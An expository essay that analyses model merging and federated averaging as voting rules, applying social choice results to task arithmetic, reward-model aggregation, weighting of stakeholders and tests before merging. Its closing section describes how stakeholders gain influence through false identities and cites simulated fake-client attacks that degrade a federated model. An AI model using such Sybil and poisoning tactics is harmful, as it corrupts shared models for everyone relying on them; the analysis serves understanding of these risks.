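# Parameter averaging as a voting rule over conflicting values

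## How combining models amounts to voting

Parameter averaging combines several trained AI models into one. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The whole list, which may have billions of entries, is the network's parameter vector. Two networks with the same arrangement differ only in their parameter vectors, so an engineer can average them entry by entry. The first number in the new model is the mean of the first numbers in the old ones, and so on down the list.

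Engineers adopted parameter averaging to save computing time and to avoid gathering private data in one place. It becomes political when the models differ because the people who trained them want different things. Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a patients' association each train a copy of one model to give medical advice the way they think is right. A parameter may then be high in one copy and low in another, and whoever combines the copies must settle on a single value. The formula for doing so, called an aggregation rule, turns several conflicting positions into one, as a voting rule does. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a joint decision, has covered such rules since the eighteenth century, and many of its results carry over to models.

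### Fine-tuning, merging and federated learning

Few organisations train a large model from nothing. Most start from a pre-trained model, already trained on a broad mass of text or images, and fine-tune it by training it briefly on examples of the behaviour they want. Each organisation ends up with its own parameter vector, usually not far from the common starting point. Model merging combines these vectors by arithmetic, without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language-model development and names the shared starting model as the most important condition for its success.

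*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method for combining models. It subtracts the pre-trained model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's to get a "task vector", which records what fine-tuning changed. Multiplying several task vectors by a scaling coefficient λ and adding them to the pre-trained model produces one model with all the skills, at some loss of accuracy. Across eight image-recognition tasks, the best merged model reached on average 91.2% of the separate specialists' accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. A task vector can therefore carry something closer to a norm of conduct than to a skill. *MAPES* (2026) merges values deliberately, by training a separate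 add-on, called an adapter, for each of several values and then fusing the adapters into one. A step called "sign election" sets the direction in which each parameter moves.

Federated learning reaches a similar place by another road. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting the data. In their scheme a central server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, the clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines what comes back:

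$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the parameter vector from client k in the current round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total over all clients. The server then sends out the combined vector and a new round begins. Weighting by $n_k/n$ gives one vote to each training example rather than to each person, so people who hold little data have much less influence on the combined model.

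With a single round, federated averaging and task arithmetic turn out to be the same operation. Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, showed this by writing the two side by side. Let θ₀ be the shared starting model and θ₁ to θ_T the T fine-tuned ones. Task arithmetic computes

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

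One round of federated averaging with equal weights computes the same expression with β/T in place of λ, where β is the server's step size towards the clients' models. When β = 1, or equivalently λ = 1/T, the starting model cancels out and the result is the plain mean of the T models. Social choice results about the mean therefore apply both to a server averaging models trained on phones and to a hobbyist averaging two downloaded models.

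### The terms of social choice

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a social choice function, which takes the preferences of n voters over a set of candidates and selects one candidate. The voters are the stakeholders, meaning the people, groups or organisations whose values enter the model, and the candidates are the possible outcomes.

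| Machine learning | Voting |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder who trains a model (in federated learning, a client) | Voter |
| Parameter vector | Ballot |
| Aggregation rule | Voting rule |
| Share of the training data | Number of votes that a voter holds |
| Combined model | Outcome of the election |
| Byzantine participant, who may send anything at all, through fault or malice | Voter whose ballot need not reflect any preference |
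| Operator of the server | Organiser who picks the rule |

Voting theorists compare rules by their formal properties. These are easiest to state when the choice is one point on a line, such as the value of one parameter. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) studies that setting, assuming single-peaked preferences. Each stakeholder has a favourite point, the peak, and likes an outcome less the further it is from the peak in a given direction.

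A rule is anonymous if the outcome stays the same when stakeholders swap ballots. As Bachmann and colleagues note, anonymity excludes every system of unequal weights, and it is not obviously right where a decision affects some stakeholders far more than others. Federated averaging that weights stakeholders by their share of the data is not anonymous. Unanimity requires that if all stakeholders have the same peak, the outcome lies there. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could benefit one stakeholder without harming another. When outcomes lie on a line, the efficient ones are exactly the points from the lowest peak to the highest. Pareto efficiency is a weak condition, because an outcome that one stakeholder loves and all the others detest can satisfy it, and so can a dictatorship, in which one stakeholder's ballot alone decides the result.

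A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting their peak. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may hold any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are dictatorships. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that non-dictatorial rules can also meet both conditions when preferences are single-peaked on a line. Proportionality requires that a group's influence match its share of the stakeholders. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use, if every stakeholder's peak is at one end or the other of a line from 0 to 1, the outcome must equal the fraction of stakeholders at 1. If three stakeholders in ten are at 1, for example, the outcome must be 0.3.

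Like parameter averaging, training on human preferences can amount to voting. Developers commonly ask annotators which of two responses is better, then fit a reward model that scores responses to predict those answers, and use it to steer the language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that in the idealised case, where preferences are known for every pair and each response's score can be set independently, the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. If developers first reduce each comparison to its majority answer, a routine data-cleaning step, the rule becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat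 in a majority vote.

Such technical details can change which response wins. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) gives an example with three agents and three responses, arranged like a federated system with a central model. A rule that uses the sizes of the agents' rewards picks the central agent's favourite. A rule that uses only the comparisons those rewards imply, so that a huge reward counts for no more than a sure win, picks a different response from the same data.

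A few systems use an explicit vote. In *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (2021), each client sends a list of parameters, each either plus or minus one, and the server adopts the more common value at each position, breaking ties at random. In *FedMaJ* (2026), clients vote on whole models. The server builds several candidate models from the same updates, using different weights for the clients, and each client tests the candidates on its own private data. A majority-judgment vote, in which voters grade candidates instead of ranking them, then selects the weights. Part of the grade favours clients that have had little influence in earlier rounds.

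### The Moral Machine average

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and very large system that averages preferences. The system used answers from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should sacrifice. Each session had thirteen such dilemmas, and the dataset contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

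The team described each possible outcome by 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many of each of twenty character types were among them (a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a dog), and the total number. For each voter they fitted a preference vector β with one number per feature. The score of an outcome x is β·x, the features multiplied by the voter's numbers and added up. To allow for some noise, they set the probability of a voter choosing x over z to Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and chose the β that made the voter's actual answers most likely. They then averaged the resulting 1.3 million vectors, and the finished system selects the available outcome that scores highest on the averaged vector.

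They summarised the models partly for a practical reason, since a car in an emergency has only a fraction of a second, too little time to poll a million models. They also offered two mathematical arguments. Ideally the summary would reproduce the average of all the voters' rankings, but they saw no straightforward way to compute that, so they tried to match the average of the voters' scores instead. They proved that the mean vector does this best for every possible outcome, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the proof, the only part of the divergence that varies is the squared gap between the summary's score and the mean voter's score, which is zero when the summary is the mean. The result is correct, but it does little to show that the mean is fair, because choosing the mean of the scores as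 the target already guaranteed that the answer would be the mean of the vectors.

Any voting rule that is anonymous, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support will provably accept the top-scoring outcome as a winner when applied to rankings drawn from the single averaged model. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify, so the choice among them seems not to matter at that stage. The averaging itself acts as the vote, because it has already combined the conflicting preferences of 1.3 million people into one vector.

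Testing was harder because nobody knew what the real voters would have chosen collectively in a new dilemma. In simulations with invented voters and known preferences, the averaged vector picked the same winner as a Borda count over the voters' individual models in up to 93.9% of cases. For the Moral Machine data, the team drew rankings at random from the individual models, applied the Borda count to them, and compared the winner with the average's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that the average can replace a Borda count on the same fitted vectors with less computation, but not that the vectors were right. Each voter supplied only about 14 comparisons to fit 23 numbers. In the team's own simulations, with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted vectors led to the correct winner only 74.6%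 of the time. The team acknowledged the shortage of data and expected much of the noise to cancel out in the mean. It may well do so, but later critics stressed that averaging can also cancel out a minority's considered disagreement.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to each make about 40 comparisons between possible results of a national transplant policy, and fitted a set of weights on six goals to each person's answers. They scaled every set to sum to one, so that nobody could gain influence by having larger weights overall, and took the mean, which they call "just one of many possible aggregation strategies". On average, life years gained received a weight of 0.37. The transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match received 0.10, with a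 standard deviation of 0.16. Weights cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means a few respondents cared a great deal about these patients while many gave them a weight near zero. The median would probably have been lower, and a policy computed from it would have given these patients less priority.

### Five stakeholders and one parameter

A small example makes the stakes easier to see. Five stakeholders must agree on the value of one parameter. Their peaks are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 16, and all of them report truthfully. The mean is 25/5 = 5. The median, the middle report, is 2. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest; with one dropped at each end it is (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3. Each stakeholder's distance from the outcome is then:

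| Rule | Outcome | Peak 0 | Peak 1 | Peak 2 | Peak 6 | Peak 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The stakeholders at 0, 1 and 2 like the median best and the mean least, and those at 6 and 16 have the opposite order. These rankings follow from single-peakedness alone, however strongly anyone feels, because no stakeholder's peak lies strictly between two of the outcomes. The basic properties don't help to choose between the three rules, since all are anonymous and unanimous and all give Pareto efficient outcomes here. A vote on the formula would divide the stakeholders into the same groups of three and two as a vote on the parameter, so an engineer who picks the mean as a neutral default has sided with those at 6 and 16.

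Task arithmetic adds a scaling coefficient to this choice. If the pre-trained model has the value 0 here, a coefficient of 0.2 reproduces the mean, but a coefficient of 1 gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 + 16 = 25, which is higher than anyone wanted and worse for all five than 16. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by testing on held-out data. That is reasonable for combining skills, but when the vectors carry conflicting values, whoever chooses the test data also influences the outcome.

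The statistician Francis Galton considered the same problem long before neural networks. One of his examples, recorded in Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, was a jury that must agree on a sum for damages. In a letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) argued that the verdict has to be the median, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure. In the stakeholder example, three of the five find both 3 and 5 too high. Galton objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a remark Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. The stakeholder at 16 moves the mean a long way, and without that report the mean would be 2.25. But Galton was writing about people estimating a quantity, where a wild figure suggests poor judgment. A stakeholder who wants 16 may simply have more at stake than the others, and we cannot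 tell poor judgment from higher stakes by the number alone.

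## Checking that a parameter vector stands for a preference

Treating a parameter vector as a ballot assumes that the distance between two vectors reflects how much the models disagree about answers. It also assumes that stakeholders like the combined model less the further its parameters are from their own model's. Both assumptions hold well for linear reward models and roughly for models fine-tuned from the same base, but they fail for networks trained separately.

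### Linear reward models

In a linear reward model, such as the score β·x fitted to each Moral Machine voter, the parameters are the preference because β lists how much the stakeholder cares about each feature in x. If two stakeholders have vectors β and β′, their scores for the same outcome differ by (β − β′)·x. This difference is at most the distance between the vectors times the length of x, so stakeholders with close vectors score every outcome similarly.

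A stakeholder's rankings determine the vector only up to scale, however. Multiplying β by ten changes no ranking, so two stakeholders who agree on every ranking can still submit vectors that lie far apart. This matters because scale affects the mean. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first feature and submits (1, 0), while another cares only about the second and submits (0, 3). The mean is (0.5, 1.5), which gives the second feature three times the weight of the first. The second stakeholder may feel more strongly, or may only have answered more consistently, since consistent answers also produce a longer fitted vector. Zilberstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by scaling every set of weights to sum to one.

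The distances between parameter vectors also depend on units. Recording life years gained in months instead of years divides its coefficient by twelve and shrinks every distance along that coefficient, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Fine-tuned and separately trained networks

A neural network's output is a nonlinear function of its parameters, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and brief fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its base. Changes in the answers are then roughly proportional to changes in the parameters. The answers are much more sensitive to some parameters than to others, so two models equally far from a stakeholder's own in parameter space may differ a great deal in how much that stakeholder dislikes them.

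For networks trained separately from different random starting points, the link breaks down altogether. Between input and output a network computes intermediate values, called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the parameters leading into and out of them, changes the parameter vector but not a single answer. A network with one input and two hidden units shows what this does to averaging:

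$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, u_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, u_2 x)$$

Network A has u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), and it outputs x for every input x. Network B has u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1). These are the same two units in the opposite order, so B also outputs x. The mean of the two parameter vectors is zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The two owners agree on the output for every input, yet neither wants the averaged model. Averaging therefore preserves unanimous agreement on parameter values but not on behaviour. Medians and trimmed means have the same problem because they also compare numbers in matching positions. The units in a layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output.

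Researchers have tried reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) described the results up to then as moderate. Starting from a shared model largely avoids this mismatch, because each unit begins with the same role in every copy and brief fine-tuning seldom changes that role much.

Adapters have a similar ambiguity. LoRA, a common type, stores the change to a parameter matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Flipping the signs of both matrices doesn't change the product, but averaging (B, A) with (−B, −A) gives zero. Adapters that start from the same initial values are unlikely to end up this far apart, and multiplying out each product before averaging removes the risk.

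### Linear mode connectivity and Rewarded Soups

Linear mode connectivity is the property that makes averaging networks possible at all. Two models have it if performance does not sag along the straight line between their parameter vectors. Earlier work defined it for a single measure of performance. Rame and colleagues extended it to several rewards, each a score for how well a model meets one standard. For every reward R_k, and for all non-negative weights λ that sum to one, they require

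$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is stakeholder k's expected reward from a lottery that picks model i with probability λ_i, so the condition holds when every stakeholder finds the merged model at least as good as that lottery. The condition neither implies single-peakedness nor follows from it. A stakeholder's reward can fall and then recover between two models and still stay above the straight line joining their rewards. A reward that drops steeply from its peak and then levels off is single-peaked but lies below that line.

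To test the condition, the team started with a copy of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, that had already learned to follow instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate version on each reward, then merged pairs of versions, varying λ from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained new models on weighted sums of the rewards, which requires a new training run for each compromise. On news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two versions' scores and came close to the retrained models. Measured by the area between each curve of results and an ideal point, where smaller is better, merging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Doubling the length of training did no visible damage. The team intended users to choose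 λ after training, so the method did not have to settle on a single compromise.

These results are good evidence for merging when standards differ mildly. A good summary is both complete and accurate, and in several of the other language tasks both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. Where rewards clashed, merging did worse. In image captioning, training on the METEOR metric lowered the other scores, and retraining beat merging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Image generation results got worse when the team added a reward that conflicted with image quality. The team acknowledged that merging would probably do less well with fully antagonistic rewards, because the models would end up further apart.

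One of their image experiments also casts doubt on treating a stakeholder's model as that stakeholder's peak. They trained one image generator on a reward called *ava* and another on a reward called *cafe*. A mixture with 10% or 20% of the *cafe* model scored higher on *ava* than the model trained for *ava*. Training is an imperfect search, so the submitted vector may lie some way from the stakeholder's favorite outcome.

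### Merging when objectives conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply, since a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaMA2-7B for each value on human preference data and scored them with separate reward models. Before merging, they also tried dropping the training examples on which the values disagreed. Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. For each value, they computed how much better the preferred response scored and kept the example only if the gaps pointed in much the same direction.

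| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain merge of the two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Trained for helpfulness, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained for harmlessness, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge after filtering | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The plain merge scores higher on both values than a lottery between the two specialists, though Xu and colleagues present it as a failure to balance them. A lottery with equal odds would average 0.38 for helpfulness and −0.72 for harmlessness. Filtering improves the merge further, but by changing the ballots. A stakeholder who cares only about harmlessness could reach 1.12 with a model of their own, but only 0.71 after the disputed examples were removed. Xu and colleagues also found that stricter filtering narrowed the range of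 compromises on offer. Removing contested questions before a vote makes agreement easier, which suits a developer who wants a generally good assistant more than stakeholders who disagree about exactly those questions.

Their paper also bounds the damage that merging can do. For two models θ_i and θ_j,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,L_H\,\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2$$

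Here θ_λ is the mixture λθ_i + (1 − λ)θ_j, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a measure of error that training reduces), and L_H is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the maximum possible penalty. This is only an upper bound, and nobody knows L_H for a large network, so distant models may still merge well, but the guarantee is weakest for the stakeholders who disagree most.

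Even where the models connect smoothly, the mean can be a poor compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The peaks are (1, 1) and (3, −1), so the mean is (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5. The sum of the rewards is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second stakeholder cares four times as much about y as about x. Both stakeholders would prefer (1.6, −0.26) to the mean, since it gives them about −1.95 and −4.15. The mean is always Pareto efficient on a single line, but with several parameters this is guaranteed only if everyone's dissatisfaction grows with distance in the same way in every direction. Some merging methods correct for this by weighting each parameter by its curvature. Xie and colleagues instead train each model on a blend of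 the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, which moves the merged result to about (2, −0.58). That requires stakeholders to train partly on each other's objectives, which rivals may refuse to do.

They also tested connectivity in value models, which score possible next words to steer another model's writing. The merged models stayed above the straight line for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humour. For the faithfulness of a summary against its general quality, a few points fell slightly below it.

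Parameter distance alone is a weak guide to whether two models will merge well. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs by five methods, and tried to predict the merged accuracy from 28 measurements of each pair. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the models' loss gradients, which describe how each model's error would change with small changes in its parameters. Greater distance between the parameter vectors also predicted lower accuracy under every method, but its average coefficient was only about a third as large. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy by 0.13 to 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for the measures of parameter distance and direction. On tasks held out of the fitting, the full set of measures reached correlations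 of 0.45 to 0.70, accounting for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation. Results also depended on the partner and the merging method, so nobody can certify a single model as safe to merge. The tasks were skills such as recognising textures or types of food, and we don't know whether the same measures would predict the merging of values as well.

For values, it may be more useful to measure the disagreement in the data before training anything. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, did this for seven pairs of objectives, each made up of helpfulness and one other objective. They calculated a conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which the two objectives prefer different responses. They also scored the starting model's answers on both objectives and correlated the scores. Then they trained models on weighted mixes of the objectives to see whether both could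 improve together.

With human ratings, how often two objectives conflicted predicted whether both could improve. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 3% of pairs, and both improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77%, and improving one worsened the other. The predictions failed when GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet every trained model got worse on the second objective. Much of that apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and an evaluator that penalizes these can make two compatible values look opposed. When the researchers blocked repetition, the scores recovered by 0.10 to 0.15 and fitted the predictions much better.

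Tsoi and Dönmez also checked whether a merged model matches one trained directly for the same compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. They merged neighbouring models, for example those trained with weights of 0.8 and 1.0 on helpfulness, and compared the result with a model trained at 0.9. In five of ten comparisons they detected no difference. At 0.9, the merged model's helpfulness score was far from that of the directly trained model, even though the two models merged to make it had been trained with similar weights. They trained each model only once, so part of the gap may be chance. Still, merging two models equally does not reliably produce the behaviour a stakeholder would expect from an equal weighting.

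### What averaging does to answers

Where a model is close to linear in its parameters, we can work out how averaging combines the stakeholders' answers. A language model gives each possible answer y a raw score z(y; θ), called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$p(y;\theta) = \frac{e^{z(y;\theta)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z(y';\theta)}}$$

Near the shared starting model θ₀, the logit is approximately

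$$z(y;\theta) \approx z(y;\theta_0) + g(y)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where g(y) is the gradient of the logit at θ₀. Now take a weighted mean of the stakeholders' models, with weights w_i that sum to one. Because the approximation is linear, the merged model's logit is the weighted mean of the stakeholders' logits:

$$z\Big(y;\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \approx \sum_i w_i\, z(y;\theta_i)$$

Each stakeholder's logit equals the logarithm of their probability for that answer, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The constants cancel when the merged model turns logits into probabilities, which leaves

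$$p_{\text{merged}}(y) \approx \frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}{\sum_{y'} \prod_i p_i(y')^{w_i}}$$

This is a normalised geometric mean of the stakeholders' probabilities. Language models generate one word or part of a word at a time, and the formula applies again at each step.

Suppose two stakeholders' models answer a yes-or-no question, and one gives yes a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095 for yes and √(0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.315 for no. Dividing each by their sum gives yes a probability of about 0.23, whereas averaging the probabilities would give about 0.46. The second model's odds are more extreme, at 99 to 1 against yes compared with 9 to 1 in favour, so it moves the merged answer further.

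A model has more pull on the merged model when it is more certain. If the second model lowers its probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the averaged probability falls only from 0.455 to 0.450, while the merged model's falls from 0.23 to 0.03. An answer is nearly vetoed if one model gives it almost no probability. Linear reward models have the same scale problem, since doubling a model's logits has the same effect as doubling its weight before the result is normalised. Longer training often makes a model more certain, so a stakeholder may gain influence just by training for longer.

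The same property favors answers that everyone can tolerate. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the combined system usually gives an answer that one of the models considers very unlikely. Averaging the logits gives 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, which makes the shared second choice the most likely answer. Whether the near-veto is a fault depends on whether stakeholders use it against answers they find intolerable or against anything they don't prefer.

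How well real merged models follow the formula depends on how they were combined. Rame and colleagues found that merged image-captioning models approximated an ensemble, which runs the models side by side and combines their predictions. The ensemble did somewhat better but took twice as much computation to run. When Xie and colleagues traded helpfulness against harmlessness, merged value models and an ensemble of them gave nearly identical results. With humour in place of harmlessness, the ensemble was slightly better for one of the two kinds of value model they tried.

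*MAPES* reports a much worse case. Its merging rule keeps only the largest fifth of each specialist's changes, then sets the direction of each parameter separately. Immediately after merging, the model's answers diverged sharply from those of all four specialists. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges responses, was 0.3%, compared with 29.8% for the base model, and recovered only after further training. A plain average of the same specialists scored 31.2% without further training. Linear mode connectivity covers weighted means of the submitted models. A rule that sets each parameter separately can produce a vector that is not a weighted mean of those models, so evidence that averaging works does not apply to it.

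In the *MAPES* measurements, the directions that would improve each of the four values disagreed in sign on about 71% of the parameters examined. Yet every pair of directions pointed broadly the same way, so some change to the model would have improved all four values at once. Counting the parameters in dispute would not have predicted this.

### Tests to run before merging

Before any testing, the organiser should confirm that all the models have the same base model and arrangement of layers. The organiser can then measure the distance between loss gradients, for which Zhou and colleagues used only ten examples per task. A large distance is a warning sign, but there may still be problems when the distance is small.

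The main test measures performance along the line between models. For each pair of stakeholders, the organiser builds mixtures with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and scores each one by both stakeholders' own standards. If a stakeholder's curve sags below the straight line between its ends, that stakeholder would do better by drawing lots between the two models. If the curve stays above that straight line but falls and rises again, the stakeholder's preferences are not single-peaked along the line between the models, and results that assume single-peakedness, including those about medians, do not apply. If the curve is highest away from the stakeholder's own model, that model is not the one they most prefer, and they may want to train it further before submitting it.

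With three or more stakeholders, the organiser should score the planned combination of all the models as well as the pairs, because models can pass in pairs and still fail together. When Xu and colleagues added honesty as a third value, the plain merge scored −1.38 for harmlessness, below both the average of the three specialists (−0.76) and the untouched base model (−0.52). If the planned rule is a median or a trimmed mean, the organiser has to test the output of that rule, because the line between models contains only weighted means.

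The organiser can test whether the geometric-mean formula applies by comparing the merged model with an ensemble that averages the logits of every stakeholder's model. Running the ensemble on a few hundred prompts is practical even when running it for every user would not be. The organiser can then check how often the ensemble and the merged model give the same answer the highest probability, and how far apart their probabilities are. If they agree closely, the organiser can use the formula to predict which stakeholder will win a given dispute and how much of the win comes from certainty. If they don't, the merged model may give answers that are unlikely under every stakeholder's model, and its parameters are not a reliable record of a compromise.

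Average scores can hide all of this, because stakeholders' models agree on most prompts. The organiser therefore needs a set of prompts on which these models disagree, and should record whose answer the merged model gives, or whether it gives a new one. A second set, on which all the models agree, tests unanimity. If the merged model changes those answers, averaging has damaged something nobody wanted to change. Stakeholders should judge the answers themselves where they can, since an automatic evaluator may favour one side. Tsoi and Dönmez's findings are a reason to repeat the test with repetition blocked and to compare answers of similar length before concluding that two stakeholders' values conflict.

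## Setting the weights

Once the organiser knows that the vectors are comparable, they must decide how much each one counts. A weighted rule gives every stakeholder a share of the weight, and these shares determine who the electorate is. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual choices in federated learning: the size of each participant's dataset, the participant's "importance", or equal weights.

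### Participants, people or records

Suppose the hospital, the insurer and the patients' association want to combine their medical models. With invented but plausible figures, their shares of the weight would be:

| Participant | People represented | Records held | One vote per participant | One per person | One per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50,000 | 900,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
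| Insurer | 90,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Patients' association | 60,000 | 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

One vote per participant suits a group of equals, such as companies that have signed the same contract. It is the only anonymous scheme of the three, and it requires counting only the participants. But an association of sixty thousand people gets the same say as an association of six. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) adds that equal weights favour whatever kind of device is most common in the network.

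Giving each record one vote is statistically justified when all records come from the same source and there is one right answer, because each record is then equally informative. The argument fails for values, because a thousand records describe a person's preferences more precisely than ten do but don't give that person a better claim to get their way. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) questioned whether the pooled records should be the target, since a phone's contribution depends on things like whether it is charging. In their example, most of the data comes from expensive phones that technical people tend to own, so the model fits those owners, who don't represent the wider public it will serve.

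Weighting by records also favours those who lose little by sharing data. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets participants choose how much data to contribute and weights each by its share of the total. In the paper's example, the benefit and burden of sharing both rise in proportion to the data. A participant then contributes the maximum if its own benefit per record exceeds the burden, and the minimum if the burden is greater. Loss of privacy is one such burden, so people who guard their data closely have less influence over the model.

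Equal influence for every person is the natural democratic goal, but the weights that achieve it can depend on whether positions are combined by a mean or a median. If each group submits the average of its members' positions and the organiser takes a weighted mean, one member of a group of n moves the result by w/n, where w is the group's weight. Weights proportional to group size therefore give everyone equal influence. For a median, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, found that weights should be proportional to the square root of group size if all voters' preferences are independent and come from the same distribution.

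The square root comes from two effects that partly cancel. A member of a group of n has one chance in n of being the group's median. But a large group's median varies less and so tends to lie closer to the centre of opinion, which makes it more likely to be the overall median by a factor of about √n. If the group has weight w, a member's influence is therefore roughly w√n/n, or w/√n, which is equal for everyone when w is proportional to √n. Kurz and colleagues call the finding fragile because it depends on groups not being polarised against each other. If each group's members largely agree among themselves, a large group's median is no more central than a small one's, and weights should again be proportional to group size.

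### False identities and inflated counts

Stakeholders can cheat under each scheme in a different way. With one vote per participant, a stakeholder gains influence by registering several times. Among the five stakeholders with peaks at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 16, the one at 16 can raise the mean from 5 to about 8.1 and the median from 2 to 6 by registering three times. Registering five times raises the median to 16.

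False identities can be cheap. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) priced fake clients at $1 each in simulated attacks on a network of 3,400 honest ones. An attacker who spent $378 controlled 10% of the clients and lowered the model's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Spending $1,458 raised the attacker's share to 30% and the loss of accuracy to 14.4 points. These attacks were meant to damage the model rather than steer its values, but someone trying to promote particular values would pay the same price per vote.

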